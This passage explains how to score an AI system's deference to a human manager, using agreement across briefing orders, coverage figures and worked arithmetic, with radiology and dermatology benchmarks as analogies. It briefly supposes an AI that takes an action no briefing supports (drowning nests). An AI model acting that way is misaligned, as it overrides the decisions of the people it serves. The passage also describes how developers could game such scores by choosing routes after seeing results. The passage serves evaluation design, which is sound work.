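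The AI models' errors were easiest to see where the experts agreed. For one task, spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, Elangovan and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed findings and false alarms. On X-rays where the five radiologists agreed, the other radiologists scored 0.98, more than 0.22 above two of the leading models. Where the five were most divided, the other radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. An average over all the X-rays would have made the models look much closer to the radiologists than they were on the clear cases, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for different levels of agreement.

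Researchers could do the same for deference, using agreement across routes instead of agreement among experts. As an invented example, suppose an AI makes 100 decisions about the gates, and researchers know what the manager would decide after a briefing that starts with the farms and after one that starts with the birds. The two briefings lead her to the same decision in 70 cases, and the AI matches it in 63 of them. In the other 30, the AI matches her farms-first decision 21 times and her birds-first decision 9 times.

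| Decisions scored | Standard | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Farms-first briefing | 63 + 21 = 84 | 84% |
| All 100 | Birds-first briefing | 63 + 9 = 72 | 72% |
| The 70 that are the same after both | Either briefing | 63 | 90% |

The AI made the same 100 decisions each time, so the gap between 84% and 72% is due entirely to the choice of briefing. Averaging the two scores to get 78% doesn't help. An AI that always takes one of the two supported actions in the 30 open cases will match an average of 15 of them per briefing, whichever actions it takes. The open cases therefore add 15 points to any such AI's average score, so the average doesn't measure how it handled them.

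A total score can also rank the worse AI higher. Suppose a second AI matches only 56 of the 70 agreed decisions but follows the farms-first briefing in all 30 open cases. It scores 86% by the farms-first standard, compared with the first AI's 84%, even though it made 14 errors in cases where the manager had one informed decision and the first AI made 7.

Reporting that the first AI scored 90% with 70% coverage is more informative. Coverage is the share of decisions that come out the same on every admitted route. The 30 open cases still show that the AI never took an action that neither briefing supported. The two briefings lead to different decisions in each of these cases, so the AI can match at most one, and its 21 matches with one briefing and 9 with the other account for all 30. An AI that drowned the nests could have failed this check even though the case was open.

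The 90% calls for caution too, because with only 70 decisions its standard error is about 3.6 percentage points. The agreed decisions are likely to be easier than average, since they include cases like the failing spillway, so the score may not indicate how well the AI would do on harder ones.

Selecting cases can also make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) started from 318 cases in which three dermatologists had all judged the photographs good enough to assess. It kept the 78 whose published labels could be divided into a valid set of diagnoses for each dermatologist. The dermatologists were less confident on average, and agreed less, in those 78 cases than in the other 240.

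Adding or removing routes changes coverage in the same way. If the researchers add a third briefing that leads to a different decision in 10 of the 70 agreed cases, coverage falls to 60%. The AI's score rises from 90% to 100% if all 7 of its errors were among those 10 cases, and falls to about 88% (53 out of 60) if none were. A developer could improve an AI's score by adding briefings until its worst decisions counted as open, or could use only the farms-first briefing and report 84% with full coverage. To prevent this, researchers would have to choose the routes before they saw any results, publish the coverage next to the score, and compare only AIs tested with the same routes.

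Measuring coverage is also hard in practice, because the manager will remember the first briefing when she gets the second. Researchers could test a model of her instead, but then the coverage figure would depend on whether the model reacts to the order of a briefing as she would.
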